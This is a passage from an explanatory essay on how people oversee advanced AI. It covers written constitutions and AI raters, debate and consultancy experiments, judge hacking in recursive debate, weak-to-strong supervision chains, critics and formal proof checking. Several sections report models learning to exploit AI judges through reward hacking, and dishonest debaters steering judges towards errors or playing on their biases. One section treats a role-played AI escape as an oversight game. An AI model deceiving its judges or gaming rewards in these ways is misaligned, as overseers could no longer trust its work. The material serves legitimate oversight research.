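This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over, since giving advice is very different from acting alone with tools. But Anthropic tested its own models in a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward.

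### Written principles, rubrics and AI raters

Much of the advice examples' effect came from Claude rewriting each draft response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learn from documents about different written specifications.

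Written principles make it practical to use AI raters, which can apply the same text to every output. If the developer revises the text, a frozen AI rater can grade all the old outputs again, which is rarely affordable with people. The labels then wouldn't mix standards, as human labels from different years do. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, because it needn't inherit the raters' preference for agreement.

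However, a single AI rater makes the same systematic errors in every verdict, and those errors can grow as the work improves, as happened with the AI judge of freelance projects.

Rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer, replace one broad verdict with several narrower ones. Raters may find it easier to agree on whether a report gives its sources than on whether it is good. But someone has to choose and weight the criteria. The makers of the freelance test and most of the volunteers who checked GPT-3.5's answers could not rely on a list written in advance.

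People also write the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists only humans as lead authors, although its full author list includes several Claude models, and outside reviewers also contributed. Developers still have to decide which AI rater to trust, using human verdicts to check it, and how much weight to give each reward, which OpenAI calls a difficult question. With AI raters, people make fewer of the judgments, but each one affects many more outputs. A badly worded principle can affect every answer that an AI grades or rewrites to fit it, whereas a careless vote spoils one comparison.

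## What helps people judge work they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Few people could draw up a timetable for a large school, but anyone can confirm that no teacher has two classes at once. Scalable oversight methods are meant to make judging the work of advanced AI more like checking a timetable. Some give the judge help, usually from an AI system that argues or criticises, and others give the judge a smaller question.

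People need help judging work they could not have produced, partly because they have little time and attention, and partly because they can't verify work beyond their own expertise. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists both among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

### Testing judges on questions with known answers

If no expert understands a piece of work, nobody can say whether a judge's verdict on it is right. Researchers therefore test judges on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised this design in 2022. It is known as sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. The judges work with the model, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'.

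Most later studies simplify the design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used questions with known answers instead of a panel of experts, and weaker AI models instead of non-expert people. Weaker models are cheaper and faster than people, but different things may mislead them.

These studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. In the experiments, researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time.

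### Ten little-known discoveries

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence before reading the debate, then did both again afterwards.

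One topic was supersonic flight, and some judges began with the false belief that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. In one debate, the honest side argued that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and it could cite Concorde. The other side argued that the government had only funded research and then given up. About half of all judges started with a false belief about their general topic, so the researchers could count both the mistakes that debate corrected and the mistakes it caused.

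| What people did | Verdicts | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.37 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
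| Majority vote of three after a debate | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the method had no effect. It is adjusted here because the researchers ran many tests. For the related question, the test compares the final accuracy with 50%.

Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four did the opposite. Consultancy, in which an adviser has no opponent, changed more minds but did not improve accuracy, with 16 people switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. It also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than debate produced.

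### How good is 57.6%?

After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right, a modest result that people tossing coins would match or beat about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but not that it made them better than guessing. Before the debate they had done worse than guessing because the false statements were plausible. Those who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% correct, so most of them were still wrong.

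The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than the p-values suggest. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The changes in accuracy, a rise of 16 points with debate and a fall of 2.5 with consultancy, are harder to attribute to chance. But debate readers had started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve.

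Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, as when someone reads about the American ban and then answers a question about a supersonic airliner's crash. They found that accuracy on related questions (58.4%) was almost the same as on the question debated. However, accuracy on related questions was not significantly above chance, and the margin of error on the difference runs from about 15 points one way to 13 the other, so the study is too small to show whether the benefit carries over.

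The choice of topics probably helped the honest side. In all ten, the technology or discovery in question really existed, so the honest debater could cite an actual aircraft or image of a black hole, and its opponent had to explain that evidence away. In a dispute over whether a company has tested a product thoroughly enough, an honest debater would have less concrete evidence to cite.

Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. In the groups the researchers pooled for this test, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those from judges who were at least 75% confident. An organiser could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to someone with more time or knowledge. But this wouldn't work after consultancy if consultancy mainly makes people overconfident, as the results suggest.

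### Voting helped and discussion didn't

The voting panels never met. Carro and colleagues assembled them afterwards from people who had read the same debate, three to a panel. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

About 58.6% of individual verdicts were right after the debate in the groups from which the researchers drew the panels. At that rate, the formula gives a panel accuracy of 62.8%, close to the 62.5% observed. For a panel of 25 such judges, it gives about 81%.

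Voting amplifies the typical judge's leaning, so it makes a panel less accurate if its members are usually wrong. Panels in which most members started with the false belief were right only 42% of the time after the debate. Adding more people who shared that belief would probably have lowered the figure. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but it produced only two more correct panels than a plain vote, the same lead it had before the debate.

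Discussion barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after they read the debate and talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes. An organiser with three judges should probably collect their votes separately rather than have them meet.

Carro and colleagues also studied discussion in panels of AI judges, where some of the results were worse. They instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true general belief and others the false one, then put them in panels of three. Judges with the true belief who were outnumbered after the debate gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

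Panels of seven that mixed five different models showed the reverse pattern. Outnumbered judges changed their minds 27.8% of the time when their belief was false and 11.1% of the time when it was true. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models.

These results are weak evidence about human juries. A model instructed to hold a false belief may stick to it because of the instruction rather than because the falsehood is persuasive. In the panels of copies, the difference between the two kinds of outnumbered judge was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence.

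### Debaters who play on the judge's biases

Debate depends on judges responding to the quality of the arguments rather than to how they are presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom judged one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a bias in human judgment. The rewritten arguments were longer, used professional jargon, contained logical fallacies or were designed to fix the judge's attention on early information.

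On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own, though all four estimates were in the same direction. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so rewrites chosen less carefully might have a smaller effect. A debater trained to win might also find more effective techniques than the ones the researchers prescribed.

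Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write each round at the same time and by producing every debate in both orders.

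The average of 63% and 41% is about 52%, barely better than guessing between two suspects. The task was deliberately hard, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most often wrongly accused. The study had no group that judged without a debate, so it doesn't show whether debate helped.

Some judges explained their decisions afterwards. Those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who tended to discuss motive or opportunity. Telling judges to look at physical evidence might not help, since the people who did so may have been better judges anyway, but it would be easy to test.

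### When the judge is a weaker AI model

In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the judges were all AI models. On nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, coding and logic, these judges did better with debate than with consultancy. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge had all the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. Even on the reading tasks, judges did worse with debate than when they were given the article.

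Debate was more useful for catching a model's own mistakes. When a consultant chose which answer to defend, judges believed it about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one. Rewards based on debate are therefore less likely to reinforce a model's errors.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

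| Model that solved and criticised | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without investigating it. These differences could plausibly explain when debate helps, but there were only five pairings, and the three successful ones were also the most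 capable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account that adds mathematics, Elasky and colleagues describe the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

As AI systems improve, AI critics will more often know better than the people they assist, but their criticism may become harder for those people to follow. Someone who can't understand the solution may not understand the criticism either, and may end up choosing between two systems on trust.

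A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and letting the two models answer each other added no measurable improvement. An organiser could therefore ask for one independent critique of each solution and skip the rest of the debate.

Debate may also protect a judge from more capable agents without making the judge much more accurate. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, AI agents chose which parts of an image to reveal to an AI judge. When the judge was a frozen model, its accuracy under consultancy fell as the agent became more capable, while under debate it stayed level. But debate barely beat averaging the same judge's verdicts over randomly chosen parts of the image.

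Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used mathematics problems with known answers and rewards from an AI judge. A model trained directly on those rewards learned to win the judge's approval without solving the problems correctly, and training with debate reduced this behavior. However, Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells, Velja and others in which models trained through debate became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

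### As the gap widens

Debate could work today and fail later if AI systems pull further ahead of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the size of this gap affects oversight. A weaker AI model tried to keep a stronger one in check in four games: debate, detecting hidden malicious code, the party game Mafia and a role-played escape from an AI company. The researchers used Chatbot Arena ratings as a rough measure of each model's general ability.

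They then calculated what would happen if people built a chain of supervisors. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

For each game, Engels and colleagues looked for the number of steps that gave the best result. When the system at the end of the chain was 400 rating points above the first supervisor, enough to win ten of every eleven decisive votes on Arena, the chances of success were:

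| Game | Calculated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting malicious code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

All four figures fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The figures are projections from fitted curves, not results from real chains.

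Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the debate game, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But human judges don't improve with each new model release as AI judges can. In a chain of AI supervisors, people could supervise the first and weakest system directly but would have to rely on the AI supervisors above it.

### Steering the judge towards a mistake

No judge can read a million lines of code, even with two debaters helping. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a hard question into simpler ones, then split one of those, until they reach a question the judge can settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed a version of this method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

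A dishonest debater could also steer the debate towards a simple question that people tend to get wrong. Suppose judges reliably make a mistake on 1% of simple questions, and the debater can choose among 100 of them. The chance that at least one will produce the mistake it needs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A judge who is right 99% of the time on average is poor protection against an opponent who can pick questions the judge gets wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate and looks for changes to the protocol that would reduce its effect.

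Voudouris, Witte and others call the problem judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper considers diverse juries as a possible defence. If three judges each get 1% of questions wrong independently, a majority will be wrong on about 0.03%. The debater's chance of finding a useful mistake among 100 questions then falls from 63% with one judge to about 3%. If all three judges make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 63%. Choosing judges with different training and backgrounds may therefore matter more than using many judges.

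Nobody knows how far judges' mistakes would be independent of each other if debaters could search for the judges' blind spots. Carro and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because the researchers had fixed the statements in advance.

### Ruling on one alleged error

Someone who can't tell whether a 50-page proof is correct may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the one before. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test of AI models on this difference. It works as follows:

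1. A model writes a mathematics question and its own answer. The question is dropped if another model can show a fault in either.
2. A second model answers the question. The model that wrote it must accept this answer or point to a specific error, such as a counterexample.
3. The two models argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each, and other models vote on whether it is real.
4. If the vote isn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decide.

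Eight models wrote 352 questions and answered each other's, giving 2,464 answers. The human work took about 90 hours, or roughly two minutes per answer. The models' scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on established mathematics contests, so the method seems to measure ability even though nobody supplied an answer key.

The researchers then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. Even GPT-3.5, which answered the questions poorly, produced almost the same ranking as the people had. This suggests that a judge can rule on errors in work far beyond its own ability. It is not a demanding test, though, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and some mistaken rulings would hardly change the ranking of models that differ so much in ability.

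A confirmed error proves that an answer is wrong, but errors in other answers may go undetected. Marro and colleagues looked at 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question in which neither answer had a confirmed error. An AI model judged that the answers in 160 of the pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other. If the model was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. Most of these pairs involved weak models. Two strong models could also make the same mistake, which this check would miss.

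The rules also penalise answers that nobody can check. An answer loses if it skips steps that a judge would need or makes a major claim without support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge is told to mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it. Such rules require the system to show that its work is correct, which is sensible when the system has more knowledge than the judge. However, judges who follow them will also reject some correct work that is badly explained.

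The method suits work in which a fault can be shown in one place. Graders found many faults of this kind in the freelance projects. The method is less suited to judging whether a novel is dull, because no single sentence can prove that.

### Critics that raise false alarms

An AI critic can help people find such faults without a debate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check each criticism. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

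False alarms become a bigger nuisance as the work improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows what a person would receive from 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Real errors flagged | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 86% |

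The critic is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one a person who learns from experience will start to ignore it. That would be dangerous if the few remaining errors were serious. As errors become rarer, a critic has to become more precise to remain as useful.

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. One method is the prover–verifier game, in which a capable model writes solutions that a less capable one must be able to verify. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes these games alongside debate and critique. Elasky and colleagues caution that the games reward reasoning that is easy to follow, which is not quite the same as rewarding true conclusions.

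### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes check a proof without a judging panel. They, or an AI system, write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules. The program checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first, and confident prose doesn't affect the result. Nor does the result depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or whether anyone could have found it unaided.

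A proof checker establishes only that a proof proves the statement as written. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true but worthless because no even prime is greater than 2. Such mistakes are harder to see in a long formal statement. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can correctly prove something they didn't mean.

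Marro and colleagues describe formal verification as powerful but limited to certain fields. They note that formal methods still need people who understand how the tools behave and can confirm that the problem has been stated properly. For example, a bridge design can include a formal proof that the structure will bear a given load, but engineers still have to decide whether that is the right load.

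Judging whether a result matters is easier than usual when it solves a famous open problem. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, mathematicians had long agreed on what the problem was and why it mattered. There is no such agreement when an AI system proposes a new theory, or a theorem nobody has asked for, so people have to decide whether the definitions capture anything interesting and whether the result deserves further work. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about scientific explanations and new hypotheses, which often can't be assessed by checking a final answer.

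People can check a statement better by breaking it into parts or testing it on simple cases. The task of judging a statement's importance is harder to break into parts, and expert panels have a poor record of doing it. At NeurIPS, two committees given the same papers chose almost entirely different ones to highlight.
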